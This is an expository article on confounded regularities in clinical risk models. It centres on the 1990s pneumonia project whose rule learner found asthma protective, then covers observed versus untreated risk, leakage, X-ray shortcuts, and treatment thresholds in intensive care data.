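# Confounded patterns in predictive models and the harm of acting on them

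## The pneumonia project of the 1990s and its asthma rule

An outcome prediction model is a statistical model that estimates the chance of an outcome, such as death, from facts about a case. Researchers build one by running a program on the records of past cases to find which facts go with each outcome. Doctors use such models to help decide whom to admit to hospital, whom to watch closely and whom to send home.

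The outcomes in the records reflect the care patients received at the time, and doctors treated some patients more intensively than others. If that care protected a group well, few of its members died, and a model built on the records will rate the group as low-risk. The rating holds as long as the care continues. Withdrawing the care because of the rating may bring back the deaths that the care was preventing.

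The standard example comes from a 1990s pneumonia project in Pittsburgh. A program analyzed patient records and produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

### The task and the data

Pneumonia was then the sixth leading cause of death in the United States. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. Patients with a mild case can often recover at home on antibiotic tablets, and most of them would prefer to. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) puts the average cost of inpatient care at 18 to 28 times that of outpatient care. But it is hard to tell beforehand which cases are mild.

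The Cost-Effective Health-Care project brought together clinicians who studied pneumonia and machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The group wanted a model that a physician could consult when unsure whether a patient needed admission, ideally one short enough to work through on paper (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*).

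The team took its records from a commercial database covering 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. They selected 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia caught outside hospital, leaving out people with AIDS or HIV and anyone who had been in hospital during the previous week. Clinicians chose 46 findings that might bear on survival, among them age, blood pressure, blood tests, chest X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma, diabetes or cancer. These findings were meant to describe the patient on arrival, but the database held the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours, by which time treatment would normally have begun. The outcome was death in hospital within 60 days, which occurred in 1,542 patients, just under 11%.

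The team randomly chose 9,847 of the patients as a training set, the cases from which a program builds a model. They held back the other 4,352 as a test set, to check each model's predictions on patients not used to build it. Because the split was random, both sets came from the same hospitals in the same months and shared an existing treatment policy, meaning the rule or habit, written or not, by which doctors had treated the patients. None of the 46 findings records what that treatment was.

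### From a predicted risk to a decision

The 1997 comparison covered eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a method that produced if-then rules. Logistic regression, long the usual choice in medical studies, adds up weighted findings and converts the sum into a probability. A neural network passes numbers between layers of simple computing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. This network had about 600 such strengths.

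The team needed a recommendation rule to get from a patient's predicted probability of death to a recommendation about where to treat them. For most of the models, this rule was a threshold. The team sorted the test patients by predicted risk and counted everyone below a cut-off as a candidate for treatment at home. The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients below the cut-off to die.

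The rule learner labelled patients only "low risk" or "high risk" and gave no probability on which to set a threshold, so Ambrosino and colleagues varied the penalty for mistakes instead. They penalized labelling a patient who died as low-risk up to 80 times as heavily as the opposite error. With equal penalties, the rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, the highest accuracy in their results, but were useless for the purpose because they labelled nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. At a ratio of 30 to 1, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients labelled low-risk died. This was the sort of model the clinicians had asked for, but its low death rate came from patients who had all been in hospital.

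Later work on these problems mostly reports two other measures, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, or AUC ("area under the curve"), is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best neural network of 2005 scored 0.863, so it ranked a patient who did badly above one who did not about 86 times in 100. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 2% risk of death to each of a thousand patients, about twenty of them should die.

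A model can rank patients well by risk but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Cooper and colleagues, for example, trained the 2005 network to rank patients by risk, and scores that rank patients correctly need not match how often they come to harm. A threshold such as "below 1%" makes sense only if the risks are calibrated or someone has checked how many patients below the chosen score came to harm. Testing calibration and counting these outcomes both rely on patients who received the customary care.

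### The rule about asthma

Ambrosino and colleagues give two examples of the rules their program produced. One assigns patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 to the low-risk class. The other assigns patients with a systolic blood pressure below 60 to the high-risk class. A doctor can read such a rule and object to it. Rule sets of this kind are interpretable models, meaning that a person can read how the whole model works, unlike models that are explained afterwards by a separate method.

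The rule sets in the 1997 comparison averaged 204 rules, so reading a whole set took patience. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule learner learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. A doctor would expect asthma, a disease of the airways, to make a lung infection more dangerous, but the pattern was really in the data. They attribute this to hospitals usually sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

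If a hospital had used the rule to decide which patients to treat at home, asthma would have counted in favour of sending a patient home. The model combined its rules by voting, so a patient with asthma and collapsing blood pressure would still have received votes for "high risk". The danger was to patients with asthma whose other findings looked mild, because the asthma rule could have decided the vote.

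The explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues state it without testing it. They don't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care, and they could not have worked that out from the 46 findings. They also write that people with asthma face a much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. That claim comes from medical knowledge outside the data, since none of the 14,199 patients were treated at home.

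An interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal gives a second explanation for the low death rate, which is that people with asthma tend to seek help as soon as they notice symptoms and then receive good care. Early treatment and intensive care may well both have contributed, but a patient who came in early and was sent home would lose only the intensive care. They would still benefit from having started antibiotics early, wherever treatment continued. How dangerous the asthma rule would have been therefore depends partly on how much of the low death rate each factor explains, and nobody has published that breakdown for these patients.

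### Why the team held back the neural network

One aim of the project was a clinical trial to test whether predictions made before admission could improve the decision to admit. Neural networks were the most accurate models the team could train, but Caruana and colleagues report that the team judged them too risky for real patients and chose interpretable models such as logistic regression instead.

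Asthma alone would not have forced that decision. The team assumed that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the networks had learned it too, and Caruana and colleagues list several ways to remove it. One could retrain the network without any asthma patients, delete asthma from its inputs, or change the training records so that every asthma patient counted as a death, a crude fix that equates receiving intensive care with dying.

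The team worried about what else the network might contain. They knew about the asthma pattern only because a different, readable model had happened to display it. A similar pattern that was in the network but not in the rules would have gone into the trial unnoticed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, so that few of them died, a network could associate pregnancy with low risk, and a hospital following its predictions would send pregnant women home. Nobody found such a pattern, but the team had no way to look for one in several hundred connection strengths, and the network's higher accuracy gave some reason to think that it contained patterns the rules lacked.

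Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight, which lowered the predicted risk. But the team could set that weight to zero or make it positive, because it was a single number labeled "asthma". Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern in the same 14,199 patients, using a newer kind of readable model that adds up one curve per finding.

The argument for the readable model was that people could correct it. This works only if a clinician reading the model will recognise a misleading pattern, which is easy enough for asthma but may be much harder for a blood test.

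### What the project's own papers contain

Almost everything known about the asthma rule comes from the 2015 paper, which describes a decision made some twenty years earlier. Caruana had been a member of the project and co-wrote the 1997 and 2005 papers, but none of his 2015 co-authors worked on either paper. In the acknowledgements, Caruana and his co-authors thank Gregory Cooper and Michael Fine, two leading members of the original team, for help with the pneumonia data and model.

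Ambrosino and colleagues, whom the 2015 paper cites for the rule-learning method, mention asthma once, in a list of the patient attributes they used, and print no rule about it. The 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues lists asthma in its tables of variables. They call the black-box nature of neural networks a weakness because it is hard to inspect a trained network or to add medical expertise that the data lack, but they do not mention asthma in that discussion or say that they are dropping the network.

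Caruana and colleagues do not name the dataset that produced the rule. It was probably the set of 14,199 inpatients, where they found the pattern again. The project's second dataset is a less likely source because asthma is not among the 22 variables that the 2005 paper lists for the rule set built from it.

The 1990s papers are much more explicit about the general problem. Their authors point out that the data contain only inpatients, whereas the decision at issue is whether to treat someone as an inpatient at all. A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Let Y be the outcome, 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, and let Y^t be the outcome that the patient would have under treatment t. Each patient then has a Y^hospital and a Y^home, and nobody can ever observe both. For these 14,199 patients the records contain Y^hospital and nothing else. Writing x for a patient's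 findings, the models estimated

P(Y^hospital = 1 | x),

while a doctor thinking of sending the patient home needs

P(Y^home = 1 | x).

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death when treated in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had stated the same assumption two years earlier. They also assumed that patients at low risk of dying would do well in other respects, such as getting rid of their symptoms and returning to normal activity. They planned to check both assumptions on data that included outpatients.

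The assumption is reasonable for a young adult with normal blood pressure and a small patch of infection, since the hospital was adding little. It fails for asthma patients if the explanation from intensive care is right. In that case, "hospital" is too coarse a label for the treatment, because the records of most asthma patients show Y^intensive care. Intensive care would have lowered their death rate, so that rate is no guide to Y^home.

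The cleanest way to learn about Y^home would have been to randomly assign patients to home or hospital. Cooper and colleagues rejected this in 1997 as unethical, because it would have sent home some severely ill people whom any clinician would have admitted and who would have done better in hospital. They proposed randomising clinicians instead, giving the decision aid to some and not to others. If patients whose clinicians had the aid did at least as well, in survival and in serious illness, and more of them stayed at home, that would count in favour of the aid.

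Such a trial tests the prediction, the recommendation rule and doctors' decisions to follow or overrule it together, without assuming that patients face the same risk in hospital as at home. It is less suited to finding a danger confined to a small group, because a few extra deaths among asthma patients could go unnoticed in an average over everyone with pneumonia.

### The later data and the fate of the models

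The second dataset, which the team had been waiting for, covered 2,287 patients at five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax between 1991 and 1994, and it did include people treated at home. In 1997 the team had planned to use it for models that predict the outcome separately for each place of treatment. But the 2005 models do not use place of care as an input. The best network used it only as an additional quantity to predict during training, which was meant to improve the main prediction.

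To estimate what that network might save, Cooper and colleagues therefore needed the old assumption again, in a stronger form: each patient the model selected for home treatment would have had exactly the same outcome at home as in reality. At the threshold they examined, the model selected 394 of the 686 test patients. Five of the 394 had died, suffered a severe complication or needed intensive care for a failing heart, lungs or circulation. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues say they do not know how those patients would have done at home. They estimate that the reduction in admissions, scaled up to emergency departments across the country, would save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars, but they call this figure preliminary and in need of experimental validation.

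They argue that the assumption is tolerable because the threshold selected only patients at very low risk and the network took many patient characteristics into account. Both help with ordinary differences between people at home and people in hospital, but not with a group whose predicted risk is very low because of the care it receives, since such a group would easily pass the threshold. The 2005 paper does not discuss the asthma rule, and its stated lesson is that researchers should seek models with the highest possible predictive performance.

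None of these papers reports that a neural network from the project ever guided a patient's care, or that the rule led to harm for anyone with asthma. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, did use data from the same 14,199 inpatients to develop a tool meant for the clinic. It is a score, based on logistic regression, that sorts patients into five classes by risk of death within 30 days. They validated it on 38,039 other inpatients and on the 2,287 patients of the second dataset. Cooper and colleagues cite a trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which clinicians had access to a mortality model's output. Hospitals used fewer resources, and the patients' well-being did not suffer.

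## What a confounded regularity is

The asthma rule correctly described the pneumonia records, in which patients with asthma did die less often. It was dangerous only when used to predict what would happen if those patients went home. The rule is therefore a confounded regularity, a true pattern in the data that reflects how doctors treated the patients but that people misread as a fact about the patients themselves.

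An exact definition needs two quantities, observed risk and untreated risk. Observed risk is how often the outcome occurred in a group under the existing treatment policy. In medicine, *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls this the risk "under current care". A model estimates this risk if its builders ignore treatment. Untreated risk is how often the outcome would occur in the same group without the treatment in question. *Prediction meets causal inference* defines it as the risk in a hypothetical world where that treatment does not exist, such as the chance of a natural pregnancy without IVF. "Untreated" can still include other care. For example, the pneumonia team wanted to know about patients without a hospital stay, who would still have taken antibiotics at home.

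### Observed risk and untreated risk

Let T be 1 for a patient who received the treatment and 0 for one who did not, and let Y^1 and Y^0 be the patient's outcomes with and without it, with death again counted as 1. The records contain Y^1 for treated patients and Y^0 for untreated ones, so the recorded outcome is

Y = Y^0 − T·(Y^0 − Y^1).

Now average over all patients with findings x. The part after the minus sign is zero for untreated patients, so its average is the share treated, p(x), times the average risk reduction among the treated:

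E[Y | x] = E[Y^0 | x] − p(x)·E[Y^0 − Y^1 | x, T = 1].

E stands for "average". Because the outcome is either 0 or 1, its average is the share of patients who die. The left side is the observed risk, and the first term on the right is the untreated risk. The product at the end is the benefit the group received from treatment. If the treatment did more harm than good, this benefit is negative and the observed risk is higher than the untreated risk.

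The formula assumes only that each recorded outcome is the one that goes with the treatment the patient actually got, and that treating one patient does not change what happens to another. It does not require doctors to have chosen patients at random, because its last average covers only the people they treated.

Treatment can also start long after the prediction. QRISK3, a model that British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those years. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a person can look low-risk in such a model because similar people later started treatment. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* calls this "treatment drop-in" and says that a model built on such data underestimates untreated risk. It also says that a model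 that estimates untreated risk correctly will seem to overestimate risk when tested on patients who later received the treatment.

The gap between observed and untreated risk may be small. In *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, researchers estimated the risk of prostate cancer spreading in a group of patients if none of them had had their prostate removed. Updating an existing model to fit those estimates improved its performance only marginally. The researchers expect larger differences where the treatment has a stronger link to the outcome. This agrees with the formula, in which a treatment that few people receive, or that does little for them, barely changes the observed risk.

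### When the order of two groups flips

A gap between the two risks can mislead even if the groups stay in the right order, but the asthma rule had the order backwards. Take two groups, A and B, where A has the higher untreated risk. Write u for a group's untreated risk and b for the benefit it received. Group A looks safer in the data when

u_A − b_A < u_B − b_B,

which rearranges to

b_A − b_B > u_A − u_B.

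The order flips when the difference in benefit received is greater than the difference in untreated risk.

Here is an invented example. Of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 have asthma. All of them go to hospital, where the usual care for asthma patients is more intensive.

| Group | Patients | Would die at home | Die under usual hospital care | Benefit received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
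| No asthma | 9,000 | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

Asthma adds 8 percentage points to the untreated risk of death, but care lowers the risk by 13 points more for patients with asthma than for the others, so their death rate is 5 points lower. The hospital's records would show 50 deaths among the 1,000 patients with asthma and 900 among the other 9,000. A model trained on those records would correctly learn that patients with asthma die at half the rate of the others. The records would not include the untreated risks, which are 20% with asthma and 12% without.

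Suppose that only 60% of the asthma patients had gone to hospital, with the same average benefit of 15 points for those who did. The average benefit across the whole asthma group would fall to 9 points, and its observed risk would be 11%, against 10% for everyone else. The model would correctly show asthma as dangerous, but it would capture only 1 point of an 8-point difference. A doctor would have much less reason to object to that than to a rule that treats asthma as protective. With these numbers, asthma appears protective once more than two-thirds of the asthma patients go to hospital.

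A flip also requires that the treatment reach more of the riskier group or work better there. Doctors try to bring this about when they send their most vulnerable patients to the best care. If a treatment instead cut everyone's risk by the same proportion, and doctors gave it to a random half of each group, the riskier group would still look riskier.

The invented numbers exaggerate the real pattern, because they make the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) about 53% lower with asthma than without. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimate that the odds were 20% lower in the 1980s pneumonia data, after adjusting for the other recorded findings. They report that this effect does not depend on the kind of model used. Nobody knows what the risks with and without asthma would have been if the patients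 had not been treated.

The choice of outcome can also create a confounded pattern. Researchers sometimes count "death or intensive care" as a single bad outcome. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that, for covid-19, the estimated risk is then high both for patients in imminent danger and for patients whom doctors had prioritised for intensive care. A policy of sending asthma patients straight to intensive care would therefore make asthma look dangerous, even if every asthma patient survived.

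### Mediators and confounders

In the asthma case, asthma affects the risk of death both directly and through its effect on treatment. In the invented example, the direct effect adds 8 points to the risk and the effect through treatment subtracts 13.

A mediator is a variable that lies on a path from a cause to its outcome, so treatment mediates asthma's effect on death. *From algorithms to action* defines a confounder as a variable that influences both who gets a treatment and how patients fare. Asthma does both, so it confounds any comparison of treated with untreated patients.

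Writers on this case often mix the two up. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls the hospital's treatment policy "a confounding factor" that distorted the prediction. The policy is not a confounder by the usual definition, since treating someone for pneumonia does not give them asthma. In the term "confounded regularity", "confounded" has its ordinary sense of "mixed up", because the observed risk mixes the patient's own risk with the effect of care.

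The distinction matters because the usual remedy for a confounder is to add it to the model, and adding a mediator changes what the model's other estimates mean. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a covid-19 model, built on the records of more than 17 million adults in the UK, in which current smokers had a lower risk of death than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so its estimate for smoking left out much of the harm that smoking does through those diseases. The model's developers warned against interpreting the estimate causally, but policy-makers at first took it to mean that smoking was protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

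That model included the mediator as an input, which hid a harm. The pneumonia models did not include treatment as an input, so their estimates for asthma included the full effect of treatment.

The second explanation for the asthma rule, that people with asthma seek help sooner, adds another mediator. When the treatment is intensive care, the formula includes the effect of early arrival in the untreated risk, because patients keep that benefit even if they are sent home. Patients with chest pain or heart disease also looked low-risk in the pneumonia data. In an abstract for a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana suggests the same two explanations, that they probably reach care faster and get more aggressive treatment once there.

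### What exactly goes wrong

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe the pneumonia case as a mismatch between questions. The model could be used to answer a question about care in hospital, but its users had a question about care at home. They object to later accounts that blame machine learning for missing vital context and to those that call the data distorted. The data were distorted only relative to the question about care at home.

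In the invented example, 5% is the correct prediction for an asthma patient who is about to receive the usual care. A hospital could use it to plan staffing, or a doctor could use it to reassure the patient. The same 5% becomes an error when a recommendation rule uses it as the risk at home, and acting on it could lead to deaths. So nobody can tell whether one of a model's patterns will mislead without also knowing what decision it will inform.

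Confounding is one of several ways a model can learn the wrong thing, and some of the others can produce a pattern that looks just like the asthma rule.

### Chance patterns and leaked answers

An overfit model relies on patterns that occur in its training data only by chance. If a hospital had records of just 20 asthma patients and one died, their death rate would be 5%. One more death would have made it 10%, the same as the rate for other patients. More data would probably make such a pattern disappear. If there were 1,000 asthma patients and 50 died, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for their lower death rate, and more records from the same hospital would only make the estimate of the misleading pattern more precise.

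It can be hard to tell a confounded pattern from an accident of sampling in a detailed risk curve. In the pneumonia data, the estimated risk of death jumps as systolic blood pressure falls below 80. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors were using a round-number threshold to decide on treatment, but they acknowledge that some such jumps may come from a shortage of patients in that part of the curve. To check, they refit the model on 100 random resamples of the data and see how much the curve varies. A jump that appears in nearly all the refits is unlikely to be an accident, but this does not prove that treatment caused it.

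Label leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that nobody will have when it has to make a prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted deaths in hospital using only diagnostic billing codes, which hospitals finalise after discharge. Their models reached an AUC of about 0.97. The codes for cardiac arrest and brain death were among the strongest predictors. The researchers also reviewed 92 published models that predicted events within a hospital stay using MIMIC, a public database from a Boston hospital, and found that 37 of them used codes from that same stay.

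A history of asthma is not leakage, because the patient can report it on arrival. The code for a palliative care encounter, meaning care aimed at comfort, is harder to classify. It was associated with 98 times the odds of death, and it records treatment. But doctors often turn to palliative care because they expect the patient to die, and the code enters the record too late to help predict the death, so it is also leakage.

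The 48-hour readings in the pneumonia data raise a similar problem, because a model used when a patient arrives would rely on readings that have not been taken yet.

### Shortcuts in X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the images by hospital alone predicted the pneumonia label with an AUC of 0.861.

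A network could easily do something similar. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems, using clues such as the markers that show left and right on an X-ray. The pneumonia network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new images from the same places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The marker in the corner of an X-ray has no effect on the patient's lungs, and a model that relies on it fails at a hospital that uses different markers. The asthma pattern came from care that changed which patients survived. It could hold at every hospital that treats asthma patients the same way, so testing the model elsewhere might not reveal the problem.

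A chest drain is a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest of someone with a collapsed lung, so it is a visible trace of treatment. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without. For MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, they found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. The drain labels are unreliable, though, since three of the five images they inspected were labelled "no drain" but clearly showed one.

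This is still a shortcut, because the task was to say whether the lung had collapsed. The drain shows that a doctor has already diagnosed the collapse, but it doesn't change whether the collapse happened. Suppose the task were to predict death instead, and patients with drains rarely died because the drains worked. "Patients with drains are low-risk" would then be a confounded regularity, and removing the drains because of it would be a mistake.

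Lasko and colleagues dislike the word "shortcut" because it suggests cheating. They point out that a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why. This is a fair defence of using such information to make predictions, and it applies equally to the asthma rule. But it doesn't make either pattern a safe basis for deciding what care to withhold.

### Who gets into the data

A pattern can also arise because some people are more likely than others to enter the records. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a covid-19 app that appeals to people who do not exercise much and to people who have symptoms or have been near someone infected. Active people without symptoms or exposure would mostly not use the app, so the active people who did would have an unusually high infection rate. Exercise would then look risky in the app's data even if it had no effect.

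Hospital admission filters patients in a similar way. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) estimated how high a patient's risk of death had to be before the hospital in the MIMIC data sent them to intensive care. The estimated threshold was 6.4% for Asian patients and 4.7% for white patients. Among those admitted, 14.6% of the Asian patients and 12.1% of the white patients died. A model trained only on intensive care records could learn that Asian patients are at greater risk, when part of the difference may come from doctors waiting until Asian patients were sicker before admitting them.

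The same process in reverse could have contributed to the asthma rule. If doctors in the 1980s admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, the asthma patients in the records would have been less ill than the other inpatients. The models could adjust only for the severity that the 46 findings captured. Some of the low death rate would then be due to who was admitted rather than to intensive care. The rule would be no safer to apply to an asthma patient with severe pneumonia.

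### When treated patients look worse

Confounding by indication often makes a helpful treatment look dangerous, whereas the asthma rule made a dangerous condition look protective. It arises because doctors give the treatment to people who are already at higher risk. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a cardiovascular model built on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. She should not stop taking her tablets, because the difference probably arises from a history of high blood pressure among people on medication, which the model did not include.

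Intensive care for pneumonia shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Healio's *Discretionary ICU admission for pneumonia improves survival rates* (2015) summarises a study of 1.1 million Medicare patients aged 65 and over. Within 30 days, 35.9% of those admitted to intensive care had died, compared with 11.7% of those on general wards. According to the University of Michigan's *Death & money in the ICU*, intensive care patients still did worse after the researchers adjusted for differences in background and underlying conditions.

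The researchers then used the distance from each patient's home to a hospital that sent many pneumonia patients to intensive care. Distance affects where patients are treated but should have little to do with how ill they are. For the 13% of patients whose placement seemed to depend on distance, the result reversed, and 14.8% died with intensive care compared with 20.5% without it.

This partly supports the usual explanation of the asthma rule, because it shows that intensive care can prevent deaths from pneumonia among patients whom doctors might reasonably have sent to a ward. Suppose intensive care lowered the death rate by the same 5.7 points in the 1980s, and that all patients with asthma received it but only 30% of the others. It would then have lowered the asthma group's death rate by about 4 points more than the other group's, enough to hide an excess risk of up to 4 points. But the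 5.7-point figure comes from older patients two decades later, and the study did not single out people with asthma.

Adjusting for more of what hospitals record may not remove confounding by indication. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of mechanical ventilation on the patients who received it, which is the average in the last term of the formula with its sign reversed. They adjusted for age, sex, a standard severity score and physiological measurements, yet ventilation appeared to increase deaths in all three intensive care databases they used. They consider real harm so implausible in this group that they treat the result as near-certain evidence of a confounder missing from the records, such as how hard a patient seemed to be struggling to breathe.

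The two errors can occur in the same model. A pneumonia model that uses intensive care as an input would probably learn that intensive care raises the risk of death, and it could still learn that asthma lowers it. Many of the asthma patients in intensive care would be there because of their history, while most of the others would be there because they were getting worse.

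## Traces of treatment in hospital risk models

Other chronic conditions besides asthma also looked protective in the 1980s pneumonia records. Lengerich and colleagues fitted the same data with additive models, which add up one readable risk curve per finding. With the same adjustments, the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with asthma, more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain, and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease.

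A similar pattern for chronic lung disease appears in hospital data from Missouri. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of Pneumonia* reports that 16.5% of 1,730 pneumonia patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease died in hospital, compared with 18.6% of 2,684 pneumonia patients without it. The odds of death were about 13% lower for patients with the disease, but a difference this small could be due to chance, and the raw rates are not adjusted for age or severity.

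Some blood tests in the pneumonia data show equally odd patterns. Urea nitrogen and creatinine are waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The risk of death rises quickly as urea nitrogen goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays flat up to 80. Creatinine above 5 mg/dL indicates advanced kidney trouble, yet patients above that level survived more often. Lengerich and colleagues argue that risk without treatment probably rises smoothly with such readings, so an abrupt change at a round number suggests that care changed there. The urea nitrogen curve bends more sharply for men than for women, which they take as a sign that doctors followed the threshold more strictly for men.

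### How a treatment threshold bends a risk curve

Doctors often start a treatment once a reading passes a memorable threshold. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases to see how this habit would affect recorded risks. They paired each of four assumptions about the treatment's benefit with each of two assumptions about how doctors use the threshold. The treatment could flatten the risk curve, limit the risk, lower the reading or give every patient the same benefit. Doctors either followed the threshold strictly or used it as loose guidance, so that the chance of treatment rose gradually around it.

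When doctors treat only patients at or above a threshold, the observed risk can drop abruptly there. Suppose, as an invented example, that a blood reading runs from 10 to 20 and the untreated risk of death in percent equals the reading. Treatment lowers anyone's risk by 6 percentage points. If doctors treat everyone at 15 or above and nobody below, the observed risk climbs to almost 15%, drops to 9% at the threshold and then climbs again to 14%.

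Now suppose that doctors treat nobody at 13, everybody at 17 and a steadily growing share in between. Over those four units the untreated risk rises by 4 points, but the average benefit of treatment rises by 6, so the observed risk falls from 13% to 11% before rising again. The curve therefore has a hump that peaks at 13.

Write u(x) for the untreated risk at reading x, p(x) for the share of patients treated and b for the constant benefit. The slope of the observed curve is

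u′(x) − b·p′(x),

so the curve turns downward wherever p′(x) is greater than u′(x)/b. In words, the share of patients on treatment has to grow fast enough to outrun the growth in risk. If doctors phased the same treatment in evenly from 10 to 20, the observed risk would simply climb from 10% to 14%. Nobody looking at that curve would guess that the untreated risk at the top was 20%, so a smooth curve is no evidence that treatment has left the risks alone.

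A jump can also reflect the quality of care. In the main simulations, treatment brings every patient to the same level of risk, which is higher than the healthiest patients would face without treatment. The best threshold is where the treated and untreated risk curves cross, and there would be no jump if doctors followed it strictly. Risk drops abruptly at a threshold set too high, because patients just below it miss a treatment that would have helped them, and jumps up at one set too low.

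This makes the jump in pneumonia deaths below a systolic blood pressure of 80 harder to interpret. If doctors started a helpful treatment at 80, the risk should have fallen there. A treatment may have harmed patients near the threshold, or the body may just cope badly below that pressure. Treatment explains the flat stretch in the urea nitrogen curve better than it explains this jump.

### Two tests for suspicious shapes

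Lengerich and colleagues wanted to find such shapes without inspecting every curve by eye, so they wrote two statistical tests. The first looks for jumps. At each step in a fitted curve f, it replaces the step with a straight line between the neighbouring points, which gives a smoothed curve f̃. It then compares how probable the recorded outcomes Y are under each version, given the patients' findings X:

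T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃).

A large positive T is evidence for the jump. The resampling used to check the curves also shows how far T could vary by chance.

The second test detects humps in the curve. It records whether the curve rises or falls at each step, then finds the reversals with changepoint detection, a method for locating where a sequence's behaviour changes. The researchers keep only the humps, because a dip usually marks the healthy range of a reading, with higher risk on both sides. The creatinine curve in the pneumonia data has a dip around 1 mg/dL, a healthy level, and a hump around 3.5 mg/dL.

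Neither test uses information about treatment. They find shapes that treatment could have produced, and someone still has to work out whether it did. The tests would also have been little help with the asthma rule. A history of asthma is either present or absent, so there is no curve to examine, and a person has to notice that the effect is in the wrong direction.

### Three releases of intensive care records

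Lengerich and colleagues also fitted models to three successive releases of the MIMIC database, which comes from a Boston hospital. They used only patients admitted to intensive care, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays in the three releases. The oldest release goes back to the early 2000s and the newest covers the 2010s.

Blood sodium is normally between 135 and 145 mEq/L, and the risk of death rises on either side of that range, as a doctor would expect. But in all three releases the risk falls again above 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The newest release also records treatments, and it shows water and electrolyte replacement increasing at about 150. The researchers conclude that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little. They warn that any accurate model trained on these records will learn that severely high sodium is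 safer than moderately high sodium. A hospital that used such a model to allocate care could divert care from the patients who need it most.

In the newest release, risk peaks at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then falls sharply, more steeply than in the previous release. By contrast, APACHE II, a standard severity score for intensive care, has a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL and never lowers the risk as creatinine rises. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rises sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL.

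The rise at 6 fits the idea that dialysis lowered the risk. The rise at 3 fits less well, because it comes where mortality was highest. Doctors may start dialysis at that level mainly in people who are already deteriorating.

Lengerich and colleagues suggest that wider use of such treatment at lower creatinine levels could save lives, but the curve can't establish that. People on long-term dialysis often live with very high creatinine and may be in intensive care for something unrelated, whereas a reading of 4 may more often mean that the kidneys are failing because the patient is gravely ill. If so, part of the hump comes from differences between the patients at each level. The researchers also report that patients with severely raised creatinine had a lower risk than patients with healthy levels, and dialysis alone seems unlikely to explain that.

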